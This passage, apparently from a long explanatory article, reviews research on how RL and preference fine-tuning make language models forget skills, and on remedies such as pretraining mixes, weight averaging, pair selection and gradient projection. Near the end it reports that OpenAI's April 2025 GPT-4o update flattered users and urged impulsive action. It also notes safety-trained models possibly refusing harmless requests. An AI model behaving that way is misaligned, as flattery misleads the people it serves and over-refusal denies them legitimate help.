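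Kickstarting worked best in NetHack, a game of randomly generated dungeons. The starting agent was an imperfect copy of a strong rule-based player, so its behaviour was worth preserving from the beginning. Ordinary fine-tuning made this agent worse, while kickstarting raised its score from about 5,000 points to more than 10,000. But kickstarting struggled to preserve the agent's ability to solve box-pushing puzzles deeper in the dungeon, which the agent seldom reached early in training, whereas behavioural cloning kept training the agent on them.

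These results limit how far the findings of *RL's Razor* generalize, because the agents in both games learned on-policy and still forgot badly. A language model trained by reinforcement learning usually gets its prompts from a fixed list, so its access to them doesn't depend on how well it performs. But it gets no practice on old skills that the list leaves out, and it can forget them as the agent forgot Room 7.

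### A reward for looking human

An agent can also lose a skill in situations it keeps visiting if the new reward no longer reinforces that skill. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem with simulated robot hands in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*. Their policies could already perform tasks such as handing over an object or opening a bottle, but often with twisted or overstretched fingers. Five people compared videos and chose the more human-like movement, giving 1,000 judgments in each of four rounds.

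The reward model's inputs were the positions and commands of the finger joints over about a third of a second. They included nothing about the object, so the reward couldn't reflect whether the bottle was open. Ding and colleagues first tried the usual KL-penalised objective, with the learned reward alone. The policies scored highly for human-likeness but did very badly at the tasks, and a stronger penalty gave similar results. One possible reason is that a few wrong finger movements can make a grasp fail, so a policy may stay close to the original on average and still drop the object.

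They then put the task back into the objective:

reward = task reward + α × c × human-likeness

Here c follows the average size of the task reward, so that neither term outweighs the other, and α sets the balance between them. With this objective, both the task reward and the human-likeness score improved during training. After four rounds, raters preferred the tuned policies in 35.7 per cent of comparisons and the original ones in 13.4 per cent, and were unsure about the rest.

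Some of the loss remained. The tuned policies averaged 0.47 success over 17 tasks, compared with 0.55 for the original ones. One task, where success fell from 0.98 to 0.40, accounts for about two-fifths of that difference. Success hardly changed on four tasks that the reward model had not been trained on.

Here the policy needed a reward for completing the old task. Practice alone would not have been enough, because every episode already involved that task. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward was adequate but the agent needed practice in the later rooms.

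### Erased or suppressed

A low score after fine-tuning may mean that training has erased the ability or only suppressed it. Training seems to have erased the ability of Wołczyk and colleagues' robot to push an object around a wall. The robot relearned the task slowly, and when it had, it still gave the original policy's actions a lower probability than before. It had found a new solution instead of recovering the old one.

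Some of the skills that language models lose in fine-tuning seem to be suppressed rather than erased. Chen and colleagues tested a Llama 8B model on general conversation before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Its win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6 per cent to zero. Two passes through 10,000 puzzles probably didn't remove everything the model knew about conversation. It may instead have treated every request as a puzzle.

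According to Chen and colleagues' summary, *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2023) proposes that a fine-tuned model can seem to lose an ability because it misjudges which task a prompt calls for, and that a carefully chosen prompt can recover the ability. For example, a model trained on puzzles in English might treat an English request as another puzzle but respond normally to the same request in French. Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so if the ability returns, training can't have erased it. Failing to recover an ability doesn't prove that training erased it, because the model may just need a better prompt.

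Chen and colleagues also cite work in which a little retraining restored lost behaviour. This is weaker evidence of suppression, since retraining changes the weights. Fast relearning suggests that much of the ability remained, but it doesn't show that all of it did.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared how their models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after fine-tuning. The similarity, where 1 means no change, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, although both models had learned the new task about equally well. SFT had therefore changed more than the format of the answers. The measure doesn't show which abilities were lost, and a model could represent text differently and still use it well.

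Rojas Nunez and colleagues identified the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that their starting model used to answer chemistry questions. After two passes of training, 59.0 per cent of these heads were still in use in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model and 72.5 per cent in the model trained further by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning figure was up from 69.8 per cent after one pass, which suggests that some of the disruption was reversible. But chemistry was the new task, so the share of heads still in use may be different for older skills.

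### Human feedback or any new reward

Forgetting can happen without human feedback. Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues used automatic checks of correctness, Wołczyk and colleagues used game scores and task rewards, and SFT causes forgetting without any reward. In all these cases, training moves the policy a long way or leaves old skills without practice or reward.

Hand-written rewards for secondary goals can also damage the main task. Ding and colleagues tried penalties on torque and energy use in four of their tasks. Average success was 0.71 for the original policies, 0.69 with the human-likeness reward and 0.45 with the penalties. In the bottle task, the penalised hand kept its fingers almost straight and never succeeded. The comparison was uneven because the penalised policies apparently trained from scratch, while the others had already learned the task. The researchers report only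 one choice of penalty weights.

A reward learned from human choices carries one extra risk. The theorem in *RL's Razor* depends on many answers being equally good, so that the policy can settle on the nearest, but a reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score. Suppose it scores answer A at 1.0, answer B at 1.1 and the wrong answer at 0. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives B, which is the same 2.30-nat shift as SFT on B alone. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy gives A 52 per cent of the time and B 48 per cent, a shift of 1.03 nats. The KL penalty made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, where answers were scored only as right or wrong, but it may matter much more in RLHF. A hand-written reward with finely graded scores would carry the same risk.

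## Skills language models lose in preference training

The alignment tax is the drop in general test scores after preference training. It ranges from almost nothing to several points, depending on the model, the length of training, the tests and how they are scored. Scoring matters because a model that has only changed its style of answering can score lower without having lost any skill.

### InstructGPT and pretraining text

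*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with versions of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and ranked the models' answers to train the reward model. OpenAI then trained the models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and a KL penalty.

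Without a further correction, the trained models scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests. These included SQuAD and DROP, in which the model answers questions about a passage; HellaSwag, in which it picks the most plausible continuation of a text; and a French-to-English translation test. In its announcement of the models, OpenAI attributed such losses to training only on customers' tasks.

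The correction, called PPO-ptx, mixes ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. The policy maximises

(average KL-penalised reward) + γ × (average of log π(z))

where z stands for texts from the pretraining data. A positive γ rewards the model for predicting ordinary text well, including text that draws on skills customers' prompts never call for.

Mixing pretraining text into preference training made scores drop less on all the tests and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little change in how much the contractors liked the answers. The models still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

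Ouyang and colleagues found a value of γ, the weight on the pretraining loss, that reversed the declines on SQuAD and DROP with little reduction in reward. Strengthening the KL penalty instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored either score. Penalising distance from GPT-3 rather than from the SFT model gave similar results. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to customers' prompts, whichever model it measures distance from. Only about 18 per cent of those prompts involved classification or question answering, while 57 per cent asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

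The comparison with GPT-3 spans both SFT and RLHF, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from training on human preferences. Some of the loss may also come from the style of the answers. The usual SQuAD score, F1, compares the words in an answer with those in a reference answer. If the reference is "1066", the answer "1066" scores 1, but "The Battle of Hastings took place in 1066" scores only 0.25, because only one word in seven matches (the scoring ignores "the"). A model that has learned to answer in full sentences can therefore lose points even if its reading comprehension is no worse. On customers' tasks that supplied a source text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

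### Small and large models

By contrast, Anthropic's early paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest interventions did not compromise the performance of large models. But one of those interventions was prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged and so can't cause forgetting.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained language models on crowd workers' preferences. They reported that this training reduced performance in small models and improved it in large ones. They also argued that developers can combine preference training with training in specialised skills without harming either.

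A larger model may have more ways to learn new behaviour without disturbing the old, but the chemistry results in *RL's Razor* suggest that size doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. Most of the later work on remedies uses models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the largest models.

### Averaging the weights before and after

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked skill loss over the course of training. They first used SFT to train OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with public pretraining data, on conversations. They measured forgetting from that point, so their figures exclude any loss caused by SFT. In each round of preference training, they generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts with the language model, used a reward model to select the best answer to each prompt, and trained the language model on the selected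 answers.

As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell, so a single test after training could have shown a gain or a loss, depending on when training stopped.

The model forgot even though it trained on its own fresh answers, a method that had kept forgetting low in *RL's Razor*. The selection method may explain the difference. If half of a model's answers are correct, keeping all the correct ones requires a shift of only 0.69 nats. A model that fully learned to give the best of 32 answers would shift by about 2.5 nats (ln 32 − 31/32), and each new round would add to that.

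Lin and colleagues then compared several remedies: stopping early, penalising changes in the weights or the outputs, training only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and averaging the weights from before and after preference training. All of them reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward, so the researchers tried each method at various settings and plotted the reward against the retained skills. Averaging the weights gave a better trade-off than nearly every alternative.

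If θ₀ stands for the weights before preference training and θ for those after it, the averaged model has weights

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

A developer can try many values of α without retraining. In the two-weight model from the previous section, training moved the weights from (1, 1) to (3, 1), which solved the new task but gave an error of 2 on the old one. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (2, 1), which has an error of 1 on each task. Stopping training early would have reached the same point, so the advantage of averaging in real networks must come from something this model lacks.

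Lin and colleagues suggest that it combines different features. Suppose two classifiers each rely on n features, of which k are the same, and each feature fails with probability p. Their theorem compares the benefit of averaging when the two tasks are alike with the benefit when they are unrelated. The difference is

F(√2 (1 − p)n / √(n + k)) − F((1 − p)√n)

where F is an increasing function. If the classifiers share all their features (k = n), the two terms are equal and similarity brings no extra benefit. If they share none, the first argument is √2 times the second. The combined classifier then has more features to draw on, and they are less likely to fail together.

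The early layers of a language model handle basics that every task needs, such as representing words. The theory therefore suggests that averaging those layers should help both old skills and new behaviour. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first 8 of 26 layers, both the reward and the scores on old skills rose. The theorem applies to a simplified classifier with a single layer of features, so it offers only a possible explanation for this result.

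The researchers then chose a separate ratio for each third of the network, which improved the trade-off further. On Zephyr-7B-β, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, this raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The model's win rate against GPT-4 also rose from 8.1 to 9.3 per cent, but on a test of 805 prompts that is about ten answers. The researchers recommend α = 0.2. By their formula that means 80 per cent old weights, and it would be surprising if so little of the trained model were enough to keep its full reward.

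The comparison may also have favoured averaging. For most of the alternatives, Lin and colleagues collected winning answers from an earlier run and trained on that fixed set, so those models lost the benefit of fresh sampling. Averaging beat a KL penalty under PPO, but they tried only three penalty strengths. Replaying pretraining text, in amounts up to four times the preference data, did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The largest amount, 400 million tokens, was only about 0.03 per cent of the pretraining data, so it may have given the model little practice in some skills.

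### Which preference pairs do the damage

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of forgetting in the training data. They measured forgetting as the drop in mean score on five tests: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science), IFEval (following instructions that a program can check), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They also measured alignment gain, the increase in the share of held-out human comparisons in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

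They trained with DPO. For a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, let

m = log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)]

which measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer. Each pair then pushes the weights in proportion to

σ(−βm) × [∇ log π(y₊ | x) − ∇ log π(y₋ | x)]

The factor σ(−βm) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the model learns the pair. The bracketed term is the direction in which to change the weights to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Kim and colleagues use this formula to argue that three features of a pair matter.

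The reference margin is the starting model's average log-probability per token for the chosen answer minus its average for the rejected answer. If the margin is large and positive, the model already favours the chosen answer, so training on the pair changes the weights but teaches the model little. If it is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong existing preference. This part of the argument is informal. Before training, m is zero for every pair, so σ(−βm) is ½ whatever the reference margin is.

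A difference in length between the two answers can distort m. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 50, m rises by 0.01 × 250 = 2.5, even though the difference in average log-probability per token is unchanged. Longer answers also contribute more terms to the weight update.

The remaining feature is the vocabulary overlap between a preference pair and a sample of general-skill data, measured with TF-IDF, a word count that emphasizes rare words. Kim and colleagues argue that training on texts with similar words changes the same model weights, so the texts interfere with each other.

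To test these ideas, the researchers sorted the preference pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data by one feature at a time, divided them into five equal groups and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each group. Each cell shows forgetting, then alignment gain, in percentage points.

| Group | Reference margin | Length difference | Vocabulary overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
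| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

The pairs with the most extreme reference margins caused by far the most forgetting, and the model learned little from them. Forgetting also tended to rise with the difference in length between the two responses in a pair. It didn't rise with vocabulary overlap, contrary to what one would expect from the interference argument. However, the model learned less from pairs with high overlap.

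Kim and colleagues' selection method, BALIGN, adds up each pair's three risks and keeps the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest totals (about 2,200). The next table compares BALIGN with training on all the pairs and on a random 5 per cent, again listing forgetting first and alignment gain second.

| Model and data | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
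| Qwen 7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Llama 8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen 7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Selection beat full-data training on both measures every time. But training on a random 5 per cent of the data also cut forgetting by more than half in all four cases, achieving 58 to 97 per cent of the reduction that selection did. Using less data meant much less training, about 50 updates instead of about 1,000. The clearer benefit of selection is that the model learned more from the selected pairs than from the same number of random ones.

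The remaining differences in forgetting are weakly supported. In the first row, nine of HumanEval's 164 problems account for about 90 per cent of the gap between random and selected pairs, and Kim and colleagues do not report how much results vary across repeated runs.

The pattern of losses also suggests that part of the damage was to how the model writes. After training on all the helpfulness pairs, Llama lost 2 to 3 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which are scored from the probabilities it gives to the listed options. It lost 3.7 points on HumanEval, 8.6 on GSM8K and 9.9 on IFEval, which require written answers. A change in format could cause this gap, though writing a long answer also leaves more room for real mistakes.

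Both models had already been through their developers' own post-training, and HH-RLHF dates from 2022. The experiment therefore measures how older preference data changes a finished assistant. The alignment gain depends only on the probabilities of stored answers, so it doesn't show whether the models' generated answers improved.

### Removing the part of an update that does harm

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, kept all the training data and changed the updates instead. Their method, OGPSA, uses 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. For each set it computes the gradient of the model's loss, which is the direction in weight space that makes the model worse at those examples fastest. It then removes the part of the safety gradient g that lies along these two directions:

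g̃ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two directions. The model trains on g̃ instead of g. The directions change with the weights, so the method recomputes them every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT.

A small step changes the loss on the helpful or truthful examples by roughly the dot product of that loss's gradient and the step. The projection makes this product zero. Sun and colleagues prove that, among all directions for which the product is zero, g̃ improves safety fastest.

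In the two-weight model, projection finds the solution to both tasks that ordinary training missed. The model's output on the old task is w₁ + w₂, which changes fastest in the direction (1, 1). The new task pushes the weights along (1, 0). Removing the part of this push that lies along (1, 1) leaves (½, −½), and following that direction from the starting weights (1, 1) leads to the solution, (3, −1). In a real network the guarantee holds only approximately, for small steps and for the losses on the reference examples.

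Sun and colleagues tested the method on safety training with 10,000 prompts. The preferred answers were refusals written by GPT-4o mini, and the rejected ones were the most unsafe answers in an existing dataset, so the pairs aren't based on people choosing between the two. The table shows results for SFT followed by DPO. Each cell has two averages, the first over four safety tests and the second over six tests of general ability.

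| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 / 49.3 | 55.8 / 56.9 |
| Safety training | 79.7 / 43.1 | 88.4 / 51.8 |
| with weight averaging | 72.7 / 48.2 | 77.6 / 54.5 |
| with LoRA | 80.1 / 32.8 | 89.2 / 42.9 |
| with 10,000 general examples | 69.2 / 48.0 | 73.7 / 54.1 |
| with OGPSA | 80.0 / 47.9 | 87.8 / 55.0 |

OGPSA kept almost all of the safety gain and cut the loss of general ability from 6.3 points to 1.4 for Llama and from 5.1 to 1.9 for Qwen. Weight averaging and general data protected general ability about as well, but lost 7 to 15 points of safety.

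The paper's headline figure, "average gain", is less informative than these averages because it averages percentage changes, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. The paper reports that OGPSA raised average gain from 19.7 to 33.0 per cent for Llama and from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent for Qwen. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama scored 1.9 before safety training, 0.3 after ordinary safety training and 3.3 with OGPSA. That three-point difference accounts for all of Llama's improvement in average gain, and SimpleQA accounts for 86 per cent of Qwen's.

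Frequent refusals may have suppressed some of the lost ability. All four safety tests reward refusals of harmful requests, and none measures whether the model also refuses harmless ones. The Qwen model trained with LoRA scored a perfect 100 on one safety test but zero on SimpleQA, and its IFEval score fell from 64 to 29, as one would expect from a model that refuses nearly everything. Its learning rate was also a hundred times that of the other models, so the result isn't a fair test of LoRA.

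In another experiment, Sun and colleagues used only 200 school mathematics problems as the reference. Qwen's SimpleQA score after SFT rose from 0.8 to 3.4, nearly as high as with the helpful and truthful examples. Mathematics problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA tests, so the projection may have limited a general change in the model's behaviour, such as a tendency to refuse, rather than protecting stored knowledge.

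### What each remedy needs

The next table compares what each remedy requires and what it achieved. The studies used different models and tests, so figures in different rows aren't directly comparable.

| Remedy | Old data | Extra memory or computing | Access to weights | What it kept | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining mix (Ouyang) | Pretraining text | Extra text in training | During training | Much of the lost ability | Still behind GPT-3 on three tests |
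| Stronger KL penalty (Ouyang) | None | A copy of the starting model | During training | Part of the loss on SQuAD and DROP | Much of the reward |
| Weight averaging (Lin, Sun) | None | Storage for the old weights | Before and after training | Best trade-off on most of Lin's tests | 7 to 11 points of safety in Sun's tests |
| General examples (Sun) | 10,000 examples | 2.2 times the training time | During training | All but 1 to 3 points | 11 to 15 points of safety |
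| Selecting pairs (Kim) | A sample of general data | One pass over the preference data | Token probabilities to select, weights to train | All but 0.1 to 0.9 points | Nothing, compared with using all pairs |
| Gradient projection (Sun) | 400 examples | 1.6 times the training time, two vectors the size of the model | During training | All but 1.4 to 1.9 points | At most 0.6 points of safety |

Weight averaging is the easiest method to apply to a released model, if the developer has published the weights from before and after preference training. Pair selection and gradient projection have the best results, but both use examples of the skills to be protected. Kim and colleagues drew their general-skill sample from the same datasets as their tests and tuned their settings on held-out questions from those datasets. Skills left out of the examples could fare worse. These benchmarks also score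 answers one at a time, so they wouldn't detect the loss of variety that can follow RLHF.

None of these experiments includes a model trained on a hand-written reward, so they can't show whether learning the reward from people makes forgetting worse. The experiments in *RL's Razor* can't show this either, because none of them uses a reward learned from people's choices. Comparing forgetting across the two sets of experiments wouldn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the models, prompts and tests also differ.

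Researchers could use mathematics problems to test whether learned rewards and human judgment each contribute to forgetting. They could train one copy of a model on an automatic checker's verdicts and another on a reward model fitted to the same checker's comparisons of answers. If the second copy forgot more than the first at the same accuracy in mathematics, the learned reward would be the cause. A third copy, trained on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of the same answers, would show whether human judgment adds to the forgetting.

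## What released models show

Developers of open models often publish the weights from before and after a stage of training, so outsiders can give both versions the same test. Many of these models have had far more training than the models used in experiments that test remedies. For closed models, the best evidence is often the developer's explanation after something has gone wrong. Neither source includes a second model trained the same way except for its reward, so neither can show how much human feedback contributed to a decline in performance.

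### Counting the answers a model loses

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 trained models with the versions they started from. It used 12 public benchmarks, divided into almost 100 subject areas, and tracked every question separately because gains can cancel out losses in an average. If a model forgets one American president and learns about another, its average stays the same, but people who ask about the first get a wrong answer.

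In this audit, forgetting is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. Backward transfer is the share that it answered wrongly before and correctly afterwards. The usual before-and-after comparison shows only the difference between the two:

accuracy before − accuracy after = forgetting − backward transfer

Qwen2.5-Coder 7B is a version of the Qwen2.5 language model with further pretraining on code. After that training, 7.6 per cent of its answers changed from right to wrong and 6.2 per cent changed from wrong to right, so its average score fell by only about 1.4 points.

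### Correcting for lucky guesses

Most of the questions are multiple-choice. A model that guesses may be right on one test and wrong on the next without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. There should then be one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones, so a model with accuracy a gets a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. To estimate how much forgetting is due to chance, they multiply the share of lucky answers before training by the share of wrong answers after it:

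chance forgetting = (1 − a₀)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₁)

Here a₀ is the accuracy before training and a₁ is the accuracy after it. The result is subtracted from raw forgetting, and any negative number is replaced with zero. The same amount is subtracted from backward transfer.

Suppose accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent on questions with four options. Before training, lucky guesses make up 6.7 per cent of the answers (0.2/3). After training, 30 per cent of the answers are wrong, and multiplying the two gives chance forgetting of 2 per cent. If no answer changed from wrong to right, raw forgetting is 10 per cent and corrected forgetting is 8 per cent. The paper gives "about 6%", and the conference version by Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) repeats that figure. The formula can't give less than 8 per cent here, because raw forgetting is at least 10 per cent when accuracy falls by 10 points.

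The formula may also subtract too little. Suppose a model knows 73.3 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 80 per cent, and training changes nothing. A quarter of its guesses are right on the first test. When it guesses afresh on the second, three quarters of those turn wrong, which is 5 per cent of all questions. The formula subtracts only 1.3 per cent and counts the other 3.7 per cent as forgetting. The error comes from assuming that a lucky guess is no more likely than a known answer to fail on the second test.

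A real model may repeat its guesses, which would make this error smaller. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training left one audited model, INTELLECT-2, largely unchanged. Its corrected forgetting was 1.3 per cent and its backward transfer 1.4 per cent, so differences of about one percentage point between other models may be noise.

### Losses by stage and subject

The table gives the lowest and highest totals at each stage of training, corrected for guessing. A base model has had only pretraining, while an instruction-tuned model has also learned to follow requests. Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem before answering.

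| Stage of training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training from a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

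Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is under 10 per cent and high if over 20. Most of the totals are low by that standard, and the researchers conclude that common training methods cause far less forgetting than earlier research on continual learning suggested. Results varied most after reasoning training on large datasets. The 32-billion-parameter OpenThinker2 lost 2.9 per cent of the answers, while the 8-billion-parameter OpenMath2 lost 28.8 per cent. A broad mix of training subjects seemed to help, but no single factor explained the differences.

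Gains were largest in mathematics and logic, and losses were largest in the "culture" and "knowledge" categories. In one striking case, DeepSeek trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on answers from its R1 reasoning model. The trained model gained 35.0 per cent of the mathematics questions and lost 3.3 per cent, but on culture it gained 2.8 per cent and lost 29.0 per cent. Its overall average rose by about 6 points, so the average alone would not have shown the loss on culture.

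The tasks test less than these labels suggest. The culture group has only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, and the knowledge group includes object counting and reading comprehension. The audit therefore shows large losses on a few tasks, which is weak evidence that training reduces cultural knowledge in general.

Larger models usually forgot less. Forgetting after instruction tuning fell from 8.5 per cent in the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 6.7 per cent in the one with 32 billion. In s1.1, a family of models with light reasoning training, it fell from 7.7 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 3.9 per cent at 32 billion.

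The audit treats instruction tuning as one stage, but developers commonly combine SFT and preference training in it. The audit therefore can't show which of the two caused the losses at that stage.

### Lost knowledge or a changed format

Some of the apparent forgetting is a failure to answer in the expected form. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that followed an answer with program code, or put the answer inside the code, where the scoring software could miss it. Others replied with a number when the answer should have been a letter. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, the model behind the 21.4 per cent in the table, often failed to follow the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

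When Harmon and colleagues gave Qwen's coding models questions without worked examples, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal. The losses were much smaller with worked examples in the prompt, which means much of the missing ability was suppressed rather than lost. For the 2026 version, the researchers also used a language model to extract the answers, to reduce the effect of formatting.

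Differences in prompting may have inflated some gains too. Base models received worked examples, while instruction-tuned models received only instructions. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, base models also had to answer immediately, while the trained models reasoned step by step. Part of the improvement in mathematics may therefore come from letting the trained models reason before answering. Harmon and colleagues attribute many of the gains to better use of knowledge the model already had.

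### SFT and reinforcement learning in practice

Harmon and colleagues report reasoning models trained with SFT or reinforcement learning as one group because forgetting and gains looked similar under both methods. This seems to conflict with *RL's Razor*, in which reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT.

The audit's tables contain two pairs of models. The models in each pair started from the same weights, but one was trained with reinforcement learning and the other with SFT on R1's answers.

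| Starting model | Trained model | Method | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | R1 Distill Qwen 32B | SFT | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | Reinforcement learning | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | R1 Distill Qwen 7B | SFT | 8.7% | 14.3% |

The larger models forgot nearly the same amount, while among the smaller ones, the model trained with reinforcement learning forgot far more. But that model often failed to follow its instructions and was limited to 4,096 tokens per answer, compared with 32,768 for most of the others. The developers also used different data and amounts of training, and models trained with reinforcement learning have often gone through SFT first.

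*RL's Razor* is better evidence than the audit about the methods themselves, because it used the same prompts for both methods and compared models that had learned equally well. The audit suggests that in practice other choices can easily outweigh the advantage of reinforcement learning.

In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues report that open reasoning models lost basic skills, including perception, after reinforcement learning that used automatically checked answers instead of human feedback. They attribute the loss to prolonged training without any term that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

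### Mixed results from merging

Averaging the weights from before and after preference training gave the best trade-off in most of Lin and colleagues' tests. Harmon and colleagues tried similar averages on three 7-billion-parameter models and found no reliable benefit.

Averaging OpenThinker-7B's weights with those of its starting version improved it slightly when the starting version had an 80 per cent share. Qwen's coding model got worse even when the starting version's share was small. OpenThinker3-7B had the worst result. With a 20 per cent share for the starting version, the merged model got 33.5 per cent of all MMLU questions wrong that the starting version had got right. It often repeated words or phrases, typically without giving a final answer.

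Harmon and colleagues suggest that training had moved these models' weights unusually far. An average of two distant sets of weights may not behave like either one. Preference training may move the weights much less, which would explain why averaging worked for Lin and colleagues. Harmon and colleagues also note that earlier successes often merged eight or more models. Lin and colleagues averaged only two, though, so the number of models can't be the whole explanation.

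### Changes that accuracy tests miss

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviour. They further trained seven released models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on general data mixed with legal or medical data. They then ran 30 benchmarks covering what a model can do, how it behaves by default and how reliably it carries out instructions.

After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4 per cent higher on a general-knowledge test and 0.7 per cent higher on a test of following instructions, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4 per cent. These are percentages of the original scores, not percentage points. A developer who tested only in English might have concluded that the training had done no harm.

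Thede and colleagues ran the training themselves, so they could compare methods. SFT caused the most harm. DPO, which trains on preferences, caused less and partly restored lost abilities when it followed SFT. This is evidence against the idea that preference training is the main cause of forgetting. However, the two methods used different data (60,000 examples for SFT and 126,000 for DPO), and DPO may have changed the models less.

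Their results also differ from the audit's in that they found no consistent link between a model's size and how much it forgot. They count any harmful drift as forgetting, including changes in style such as shorter or longer answers. They acknowledge that whether such a change does harm depends on the user. A shorter answer also doesn't show that a model has lost a skill.

Calibration is another property that an accuracy test can miss. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards.

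The KL-penalised objective may explain OpenAI's result. In the earlier example with a weak penalty, a slight preference in the reward model raised an answer's probability from 50 to 99.3 per cent. If a model splits its probability evenly between two possible answers, the same shift would put nearly all of it on one without making that answer any more likely to be correct. But OpenAI compared the model before and after all of post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

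### Flattery in GPT-4o

The best-documented failure of a released model is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Late on 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

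OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April 2025, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, posted on 2 May, says that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, as they do in a robot's shaped reward.

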